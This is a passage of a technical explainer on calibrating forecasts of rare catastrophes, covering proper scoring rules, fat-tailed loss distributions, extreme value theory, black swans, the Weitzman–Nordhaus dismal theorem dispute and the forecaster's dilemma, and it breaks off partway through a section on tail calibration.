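# Calibrating Forecasts of Rare Catastrophes and Their Economic and Secondary Consequences

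## What it means for a forecast of a rare catastrophe to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, and events given a 1% chance happen about once in a hundred. A weather service can check its calibration fairly quickly because it forecasts rain every day and knows by the next morning whether it rained. Nobody can quickly check the calibration of forecasts of a pandemic that kills tens of millions, a war between great powers, a collapse of the banking system or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, because these events are rare and some have never happened. Governments, insurers and banks still have to decide how much to spend on them, and those decisions depend on how likely they think the events are and how bad they would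 be, even if nobody writes the numbers down.

### Likelihood, direct damage and what follows

"How big is the risk?" combines several questions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later phrased the parts of each triplet as questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

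It helps to separate a catastrophe's direct damage from its secondary consequences, because the evidence on the two differs. Secondary consequences are effects that reach people through other systems rather than directly from the shock. For a pandemic, one question is how likely a new pathogen is to spread across the world in a given year. A second is how many people it would infect and kill, which is the direct damage. A third is what secondary consequences would follow, such as closed schools, broken supply chains, higher prices and changed politics.

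The British government makes a similar division in its National Risk Register, the public list of the most serious risks facing the United Kingdom. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact, assuming that up to half the population develops symptoms. It also rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, and warns of a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport.

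A forecaster can be right on one of these questions and badly wrong on another. For example, a forecast might get the yearly chance of a pandemic about right but the death toll wrong by a factor of ten. Where losses have a fat tail, meaning that very large losses are common enough to dominate the total, the error in size may matter more than any error in likelihood. Forecasts of secondary consequences are the hardest to check, because a forecast such as "if there is a pandemic, schools will close for more than a month" can be scored only if a pandemic occurs.

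### Forecasts, scenarios and base rates

A forecast gives the probability of an event that is defined clearly enough for people to agree later whether it happened. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible course of events, usually without a probability. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' climate science body, says its scenarios are based on a consistent set of assumptions and are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

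Each year American bank regulators publish a baseline path for the economy and a "severely adverse" one. For 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation described the baseline as in line with a survey of private forecasters and the severe path as "not a forecast" but a hypothetical test of strength, according to Reg Report's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *2026 final supervisory stress test scenarios* (2026) explains that officials estimate what large banks would lose in such a recession and base capital requirements partly on the result. Because the severe path doesn't predict a recession, regulators are not wrong if none comes, nor can they claim foresight if one does. Calibration therefore doesn't apply to this kind of scenario, though one can ask whether it was severe enough to be useful.

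The British register combines planning scenarios with forecasts. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst case, the severe but plausible version of an event that a government chooses to plan for. The Cabinet Office says this is "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". But the register also gives each worst case a likelihood, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page defines as the percentage chance of it occurring at least once in the assessment period. That likelihood makes the scenario a forecast that someone could in principle check, though a range as wide as 5–25% makes the check weak.

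Calibration is harder to judge when forecasts use words instead of numbers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster who seems wrong can always claim that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe a damaging example from 1961. The American joint chiefs of staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean a higher probability.

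A numerical forecast usually starts from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Mellers and colleagues used the record of 1970 to 2007 to put the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million. But a war with North Korea, or a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenseless, may have no obvious class of past events to count. Kaplan uses "frequency" for things that repeat and "probability" for the degree of confidence that the evidence justifies in a single case. Calibration connects the two, because a degree of confidence in one event can be checked once many other events have been assigned the same probability.

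### How to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common scores, written so that lower is better, are:

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Mellers and colleagues discuss the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave this a 40% chance gets a Brier score of 0.16 if Assad stays and 0.36 if he goes. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. This is why Brier's original score runs from 0 to 2, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes.

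Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

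q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p = q. For the logarithmic score, the corresponding penalty is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Plain accuracy, the share of events on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, lacks this property. A forecaster who rounds every 1% down to 0% gets the same accuracy score, so accuracy is nearly useless for judging forecasts of catastrophes.

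A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the likely candidates from the unlikely ones. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% cases comes true and none of her 0.5% cases do.

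The Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead of the uninformative one, even though her calibration is worse. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the classic split of the score into calibration (how far each stated probability lies from the frequency observed when the forecaster uses it) and refinement (how much outcomes vary among events with the same stated probability). Lower is better for both. The uninformative forecaster scores 0 on calibration and 0.0099 on refinement, for a total of 0.0099. The informed forecaster scores about 0.0005 and 0.0080, for a total of about 0.0085.

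### Why rarity defeats ordinary checking

Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance of 1% each year, independent of other years. The chance that a century passes without it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the true chance were 3%, a century would still pass without it about 5% of the time. A century without the catastrophe is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of 3%, 1%, or one in a million.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for surgeons who report operations with no deaths or complications. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the probability p at which n trials would pass without the event only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about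 3. A hundred years without a catastrophe therefore give an upper limit of about 3% a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 such years with the underlying risk unchanged throughout, an assumption few people would accept for war or technology.

An upper limit also leaves open how far below it the true rate lies. In Kaplan's example, if none of a hundred laboratory mice falls ill, the experimenter can rule out high rates of illness but has learned little about what the true rate is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback observe in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for confidence bounds breaks down when the count is zero. A Bayesian can still produce an estimate by starting from a prior, a distribution of belief held before seeing the data, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. After a hundred years without a catastrophe, a prior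 that treats all rates as equally plausible gives an average estimate of just under 1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives half that.

The shortage of events also limits scoring rules. Suppose the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% every year while another says 0.1%. The second forecast is too low by a factor of ten, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know that.

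| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score per year | 0.009900 | 0.009981 |
| Expected logarithmic score per year | 0.0560 | 0.0701 |
| Total Brier score over a century with no event | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Total logarithmic score over a century with no event | 1.005 | 0.100 |

The expected Brier scores differ by 0.000081, which is (0.01 − 0.001)², and the expected logarithmic scores differ by about 0.014. These gaps can't be compared directly, because the two scores have different units and the logarithmic score varies more from year to year. A better comparison is the time it takes for the difference in average scores to reach twice its standard error, which is nearly 2,000 years under the Brier score and a little under 1,100 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore about twice as fast at distinguishing the forecasters, but still far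 too slow to be practical. In the 37% of centuries without an event, the forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score under both rules.

The logarithmic score is infinite when an event happens to which the forecaster gave zero probability (*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, 2025). Practitioners sometimes cap the penalty. One option in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when scoring the outcome. *AlphaBet* shows that the capped score is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes the chance is below 0.001 gets the best expected score by reporting zero, which a scoring rule for catastrophes ought to discourage.

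Pooling two thousand forecasts of 1% across many hazards and countries would test calibration as well as observing a single hazard for two thousand years, if the events were independent. Often they are not, and Paleka and colleagues remark that an event like COVID-19 is likely to affect virtually every question of real-world relevance. Pooling also tests only whether the forecasts are right on average. If half of the hazards that someone puts at 1% have a true chance of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated even though each one is wrong.

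Averaging scores across rare and common events can also hide skill on the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, half of them coin tosses and half events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.1.

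Checking the calibration of rare-event forecasts also requires a more accurate record of outcomes than usual. The same paper cites an error rate of 1–5% when software is used to determine how questions turned out. For events with a true chance of 0.1%, errors at that rate would outnumber the real cases by at least ten to one.

### What stands in for a long record of outcomes

Statistical theory offers ways to estimate the chance of losses larger than any yet observed. It also gives reasons to distrust those estimates, including what Nassim Taleb calls black swans, extreme events outside regular expectations. Historical records of pandemics, wars and economic collapses supply base rates over centuries, but the world has changed since. Engineers and insurers model how a system fails, computing both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario, as Paté-Cornell (2025) describes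 in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. Later disasters sometimes test their models. COVID-19 is a single case, but it is unusually well documented, so people can compare earlier plans and forecasts with what happened to deaths, output, prices and schooling. Scored forecasts of more common events show who is calibrated on those events, though it remains unclear whether the skill carries over to chances of one in a thousand. In experiments on judgment, researchers can set the true probability themselves and observe how people use it. Surveys and tournaments collect probabilities for catastrophes that have not happened, both from subject experts and from superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate short-term forecasts. For AI catastrophes, which have the shortest record, researchers also build risk models and scenarios, whose numbers depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

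## Fat tails and black swans: the statistical theory

When the record of outcomes is too short to check a forecast, a statistician can still study how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. If losses follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the chance falls very fast. Only 0.13% of outcomes are more than three standard deviations above the mean (Conte and Kelly 2021). About one in a billion are more than six above it. For many kinds of loss, the chance falls more slowly, and the largest losses often fit a power law.

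### Power laws and the missing part of the average

A loss X has a power-law tail if, for large x,

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. Doubling the size of the loss divides its chance by 2^α, so with α = 1 a loss twice as large is half as likely, and with α = 3 it is an eighth as likely.

The exponent also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. Losses of about size x contribute x times their density to the mean, an amount proportional to x^(−α). The sum of these contributions over all sizes is finite only if α is greater than 1. The variance depends on the squares of the losses, so it is finite only if α is greater than 2. When α is 1 or less, the average of past losses tends to keep rising as the record grows, because there is no finite mean for it to converge to.

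The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, which follows a power law exactly from some minimum loss m upwards: P(X > x) = (m/x)^α. Its mean is αm/(α − 1), and the events with a chance of p or less supply a share p^(1 − 1/α) of that mean. With a minimum loss of $1 million:

| | α = 1.1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $11 million | $1.5 million |
| Loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded | $534 million | $10 million |
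| Average of the losses beyond that point | $5.9 billion | $15 million |
| Share of the mean that those losses supply | 53% | 1% |

At α = 1.1, more than half of the average loss comes from events that most records don't contain. A record of 100 losses has a 90% chance of containing none of the 1-in-1,000 events, and the expected average of such a record is about $5.1 million, less than half of the true figure. In the other 10%, even one such event adds at least $5.3 million to the average and may add far more. The average of past losses is correct on average across all possible records, but most records give a figure that is too low and a few give one that is much too high. As records get longer, the share that are too low approaches 1/α, which here is 91%. Halving the typical error takes about 2,000 times as many losses, compared with four times as many for a thin-tailed quantity.

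*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes the total claims in an insurance portfolio as "naturally dominated by the larger components" and uses marine liability claims to illustrate a very heavy tail.

Ordinary cases reveal little about which kind of tail a quantity has. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman showed this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted a Pareto and a normal distribution to the same two points: a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 6°C or more, the Pareto curve gives 6% and the normal curve 2%. For 10°C or more, the Pareto curve gives 1.4% and the normal curve about 7 in ten million, which is 20,000 times smaller. Weitzman described this sort of curve-fitting as "little more than conjectural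 speculation", but used it to show how much depends on the choice of distribution, which modelers make almost casually.

### Estimating losses beyond the record

Extreme value theory gives a better reason for choosing one curve over another. Its central result, which Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved, concerns the amounts by which losses overshoot a threshold. For a wide class of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

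P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) notes that analysts often use the fitted curve to extrapolate beyond the observed sample, which forecasters of catastrophes need to do.

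*Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) applies the method to 2,156 inflation-adjusted Danish fire losses of more than 1 million kroner from 1980 to 1990.

1. Choose a threshold. McNeil plotted the average excess over each possible threshold. An upward line indicates a fat tail, and a straight one suggests that the generalized Pareto distribution fits. The plot straightened at about 10 million kroner, which 109 losses exceeded.
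2. Fit the distribution to the excesses. This gave ξ = 0.50 and σ = 6.98, and therefore a tail exponent of about 2.
3. Multiply by the share of losses above the threshold, 109/2,156. The chance that a loss exceeds 50 million, for example, is 0.0506 × (1 + 0.497 × 40/6.98)^(−1/0.497), or about 1 in 300.
4. Read off the loss for a chosen probability. The loss that one fire in 1,000 exceeds is 95 million kroner.

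The yearly exceedance probability also depends on the number of fires. Denmark had about 196 losses of this kind a year, so if they were independent, the chance of at least one above 95 million in a given year was about 18%.

McNeil then varied the threshold and the data:

| Threshold and data | Tail exponent | 1-in-1,000 loss (million kroner) | 1-in-10,000 loss (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
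| 4 million | 1.4 | 147 | 770 |
| 10 million | 2.0 | 95 | 306 |
| 20 million | 1.5 | 103 | 477 |
| 10 million, largest loss removed | 2.6 | 77 | 201 |
| 10 million, one loss of 350 million added | 1.7 | 118 | 469 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 million to 4 million raises the estimated 1-in-1,000 loss by half and more than doubles the estimated 1-in-10,000 loss. Deleting one fire out of 2,156 cuts the estimated 1-in-1,000 loss by about a fifth. Denmark should expect a 1-in-10,000 loss about twice a century, and McNeil had to estimate its size from eleven years of data in which the largest fire cost 263 million.

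The theorem doesn't determine the right threshold. If the threshold is too low, the theorem may not apply to the losses above it, and if it is too high, too few losses remain to fit. McNeil thought a value between 4 and 10 million sensible. He also observed that an insurer's commercial interests could influence the choice, since a cautious insurer would favor the lower threshold, while one competing for customers would favor the higher one, which gives cheaper policies. Even with the threshold fixed at 10 million, the standard error of ξ is 0.14, so the 95% range for the tail exponent runs from about 1.3, where the variance doesn't exist, to 4.5.

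These limitations do not make extreme value theory worse than its rivals. When McNeil fitted two standard curves to all the losses at once, the 1-in-10,000 loss was 239 million under one and 1,453 million under the other. Extreme value theory narrowed the gap, but a large one remained. The theory also assumes that losses are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. McNeil considered this a plausible first assumption for Danish fires, but noted that dry summers, costlier buildings and better safety measures, among other things, could undermine it. The assumption is harder to defend for wars and pandemics, which also provide far fewer cases than McNeil's 2,156 fire losses.

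### When losses have an upper limit

A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean, but no pandemic can kill more people than are alive, so the mean death toll must be finite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) proposed a way to estimate the mean of such bounded losses in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. They call the result a shadow mean because it includes the part of the mean that is missing from the observed losses.

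Let L be the smallest loss that counts and H the largest possible. The data alone can't distinguish a very high limit from no limit at all, since observed losses come nowhere near it. Taleb and Cirillo therefore transform each loss Y into a "dual" loss Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

For losses much smaller than H, Z is almost equal to Y, so the transformation barely changes the observed data. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to Z, then transforms back to compute the mean of Y. Cutting the fitted curve off at H would also give a finite mean, but the smooth transformation lets the analyst apply extreme value theory for unlimited fat tails.

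*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemics, with the world population of 7.7 billion as the limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that every pandemic under study kills at least 1 million people and that Z follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.8. The mean of Z is infinite, but the shadow mean of Y is about 24 million deaths. With an exponent of 0.5, the shadow mean is about 155 million. The limit makes the mean finite, but the result still depends heavily on the exponent, which has to be estimated from a small number of events.

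Shadow values can also be computed for other quantities. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates the shadow standard deviation of war deaths at about three times the sample standard deviation, but warns that standard deviations are unreliable with tails this fat. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb's technical book, lists operational losses and environmental damage as further uses.

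### Black swans

These methods all extrapolate from events of a known kind. Taleb's more famous argument, in *The Black Swan* (2007), also covers events without precedent in the record. He defines a black swan as an event with three properties: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterward construct explanations that make it look predictable.

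Taleb distinguishes quantities such as human height, where no single observation can change the average of a large sample much, from quantities such as wealth or financial losses, where one observation can outweigh all the others. In the second group, a few extreme events have most of the impact, and past data are least informative about those events. Taleb illustrates the danger with a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days. Each feeding strengthens the evidence that the farmer is kind, so the evidence is strongest just before the farmer kills the turkey. Because people can easily explain such shocks afterwards, they overestimate their ability to forecast the next one. Taleb concludes that people should put less effort into predicting extreme events and more into limiting the harm they could suffer from them.

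Forecasters can miss a catastrophe in two ways, which call for different remedies. They may know the kind of event but have no record of one so large, as with a pandemic deadlier than any before it. Taleb calls extreme events that a power law makes conceivable "gray swans", and extreme value theory can at least give a rough idea of their chances. Forecasters may also fail to consider a kind of event at all. Taleb's example is a casino that had spent heavily on managing its gambling risks. Its largest losses, or near losses, came from a tiger that maimed its star performer, a contractor who tried to blow up the building, an employee who failed to file tax forms and the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Fitting a tail exponent to gambling losses would not have helped with any of these. The casino could have included past surprises in its data by counting all large losses, whatever their cause,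 but this works only if new kinds of disaster keep occurring at about the same rate as before.

Critics often object that someone foresaw most of the events called black swans. Michele Wucker argued in *The Gray Rhino* (2016) that many crises come from obvious threats that leaders neglected. Three years before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the economist Raghuram Rajan warned that financial innovation might be making a severe crisis more likely. If there were warnings like this, calling the event a black swan may simply excuse the people who ignored them.

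Taleb replies that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 surprised the victims but not the people who planned them. This answers the objection, but it also means that nobody can count black swans or estimate how often they occur without specifying whose expectations they mean.

The objection is also weaker than it seems. Among thousands of commentators, a few will have warned of almost anything, so finding a correct warning afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have recognized it as correct in advance. To judge that, one would need to know how many of the same person's other warnings were wrong.

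### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Fat tails also affect decisions about how much to spend on prevention. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the harm from each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the products. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes this sum may have no stable value. He called this finding the dismal theorem.

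Weitzman asks how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. The poorer they might be by then, the more that unit is worth. He assumes that an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to someone consuming C, where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving someone's consumption quadruples the value of an extra unit, and that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

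He then assumes that the logarithm of future consumption varies around a known mean with an unknown spread. People must estimate the spread from n past observations and some prior belief. Even if the distribution is normal for any given spread, averaging over all the spreads that the evidence allows produces a fatter tail. The probability density at z units below the mean, on the logarithmic scale, falls only as a power of z, roughly z^(−(n+k)), where k reflects the strength of prior knowledge.

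Meanwhile, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, like e^(ηz). The exponential eventually dominates for any finite amount of data, so the expected value is infinite. For example, if n + k = 10 and η = 2, the product of the two terms falls until z = 5 and then rises, and by z = 20 it is about ten million times its minimum.

These values of z correspond to extreme poverty. At z = 5, consumption is 0.7% of its central value, and at z = 20 it is two billionths, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore added a minimum level of consumption, D, below which society in effect dies. He tied D to λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction:

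D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

With η = 2, a λ of 100 gives a minimum of about 1% of present consumption, and a λ of 1,000 gives 0.1%. A λ of 100 is roughly in line with estimates of the value people put on their own lives. The theorem is that the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit as λ grows.

The choice of λ matters even when the expected value is finite. At the minimum, an extra unit is worth about 10,000 times as much as today if λ is 100, and about a million times as much if λ is 1,000. A future exactly like the present would give an expected value of 1 before discounting. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ending up at the minimum adds about 1 to that if λ is 100, and about 100 if λ is 1,000. Weitzman argued that simply ruling out infinities makes the result depend on an arbitrary limit. He accepted that strong prior knowledge that total damage has a limit would solve the problem.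 So would enough data relative to λ, because for any fixed λ the estimate converges on the true value as observations accumulate.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's necessary conditions fail in a wide range of cases. He gave the reasons in more detail in a later discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

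Nordhaus first criticized the assumption that consumption near zero is infinitely bad. Weitzman's utility function implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of destroying humanity is only 10^(−1,000,000). He thought this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when prevention is ruinously expensive. If total collapse is extremely bad but not infinitely so, the expected loss is finite.

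Nordhaus also argued that the theorem requires a tail that is fat enough relative to risk aversion. In his simplified version, the chance that consumption falls below c shrinks like c^a as c approaches zero, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as a is greater than η. To estimate a, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The fitted exponent was 4.2 for falls of more than about 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Both are above the η of 2 that Weitzman used, so Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

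But the evidence for the worst collapses is thin. The figure of 2.4 has a standard error of 0.75, which Nordhaus acknowledged is too small because his periods overlap. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Nordhaus applies the power law to consumption itself, while Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail near zero much fatter. National collapses can't show which version describes a global catastrophe, because the rest of the world went on trading and sending aid during them.

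His point about policy seems stronger. The theorem is about the expected value of the future, while a cost-benefit analysis measures how much a policy changes that value. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies, even if they dominate the total.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to the first of these papers, Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in all his own models. He argued that if that function is unreliable in extreme cases, Nordhaus's more reassuring results depend on an equally uncertain choice. He made a similar criticism of the damage formula in Nordhaus's climate model. Extended to 10°C of warming, the formula implies a loss of 19% of world output. If that loss occurred in two centuries, it would be equivalent to cutting yearly growth from 2% to 1.9%. Weitzman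 conceded that the formula was never meant for such temperatures, and that a fat tail for temperature has little economic effect unless damage at high temperatures is much worse than the formula implies.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less than their dispute suggests. Nordhaus reported finding "no loaded gun" but accepted that tail events can matter greatly, and in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) he found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. His draft illustrates a practical check with building codes for earthquakes. A planner works out how far from a fault to allow construction while ignoring earthquakes rarer than 1 in 100 years, then repeats the exercise with cutoffs of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the recommended distance levels off, the planner can stop. If it keeps growing, the analysis has no stable answer, which is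 the situation Weitzman feared.

*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022) looks for the same problem in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, by estimating their tail exponent. Results from two of three widely used models don't support the theorem. Results from the third do at low discount rates, which give future harm nearly as much weight as present harm, and a pooled analysis of published estimates gives it qualified support. These tests can detect a fat tail in what the models produce, but they would miss one if a model's damage formula were too mild at high temperatures, as Weitzman believed Nordhaus's was.

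## Can forecasts of extreme losses be checked at all?

An estimated 1-in-1,000 loss is a forecast. Checking such forecasts by waiting for large losses and seeing who expected them can favor bad forecasters, however long the record is. Journalists, courts and voters do this after most disasters. Statisticians have proposed better methods, but these need far more data than catastrophes provide.

### The forecaster's dilemma

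After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers sought out economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses these cases to introduce a statistical problem with judging forecasts only after extreme events.

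If a critic scores a forecaster only in years when disaster struck, the forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster with certainty every year. The Brier score in those years is (p − 1)², where p is the forecast probability of disaster and lower scores are better, so p = 1 gets the best score. False alarms carry no penalty because nobody scores the quiet years. A forecaster who honestly says 1% looks incompetent, with a score of about 0.98 when the worst possible is 1.

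The same thing happens with forecasts of size. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable signal and unpredictable noise, which makes up two-thirds of the variance. A perfect forecaster knows the signal. A second forecaster doesn't and always gives the long-run distribution. An "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table gives two proper scores, the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lower is better for both. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for "will the outcome be at most z?" over every possible z.

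| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | Log score, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% only | Log score, top 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. This happens because noise usually contributes a lot to extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecaster's central estimate averages 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 1.17 too high. If the signal is strong enough, the perfect forecaster does better on these outcomes too, so the problem is worst in fields where little is predictable. Lerch and colleagues suggest macroeconomics and seismology as examples.

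They found the same reversal in real forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the best of four models had parameters and volatility that changed over time. When they counted only the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with constant volatility was best. Judged on high-inflation quarters alone, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

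*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that sorting forecasts by what happened and scoring each group separately also biases the evaluation. A critic can avoid this bias by sorting forecasts by what the forecaster said, for example by taking every forecast that gave at least a 10% chance of disaster and counting how many disasters followed.

Scoring only disasters rewards alarmists. Another way to avoid this is to score every occasion but give more weight to the tail. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier scores only for values of z above a chosen threshold, and it remains proper. In the simulation it ranked the perfect forecaster first again, with a score of 0.018 against 0.019 for the long-run distribution and 0.575 for the extremist. But if no loss in the record exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above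 it. The forecaster who put the least there gets the best score, even if that forecast understates the risk. When Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a fat-tailed distribution, tests based on this score favored a thin-tailed forecast more often as the threshold rose.

### Why a good score doesn't guarantee a good tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more general limit. Suppose losses follow a distribution G, and forecasts are scored by any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. If the permitted forecasts include some distribution F with a fatter tail than G, along with every mixture of F and G, then forecasts with the wrong tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best possible.

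The proof mixes a small share λ of F into G. The expected penalty for reporting this mixture is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so it approaches zero as λ does. But for any λ above zero, F's fatter tail still dominates at large enough losses.

For example, suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a tail exponent of 3. A forecaster reports a mixture that gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1. The mistake worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 0.00001 per loss, less than a thousandth of the yearly gap between the forecasters who said 1% and 0.1% in the earlier example. Yet the forecaster overstates the chance of a loss above $1 billion by a factor of about 500.

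The result depends on allowing mixtures. If forecasters agreed in advance that losses followed an exact Pareto distribution, the logarithmic score could distinguish an exponent of 3 from one of 1.1, because the two distributions also differ for ordinary losses. But they would then be assuming the shape of the tail, which is what they wanted to check.

Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no scoring function makes the true tail exponent the uniquely best report. A critic can score forecasts of less extreme quantities, such as the loss that one year in 100 exceeds, and can score the average loss beyond that point if the forecaster reports both numbers. Even then, scores may vary so much that realistic samples are too small. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) write in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules at once doesn't avoid the theorem. *Distributional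 Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machine-learning forecasts, lists both the theorem and the need for large samples among its limitations.

### Tail calibration

The usual check on forecasts of size is to see where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Extreme outcomes contribute so little to this check that a forecast can pass it with a badly wrong tail, so Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly.

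For tail calibration, the analyst picks a high threshold t and checks two things:

- **Occurrence.** The number of outcomes above t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, should be close to 1.
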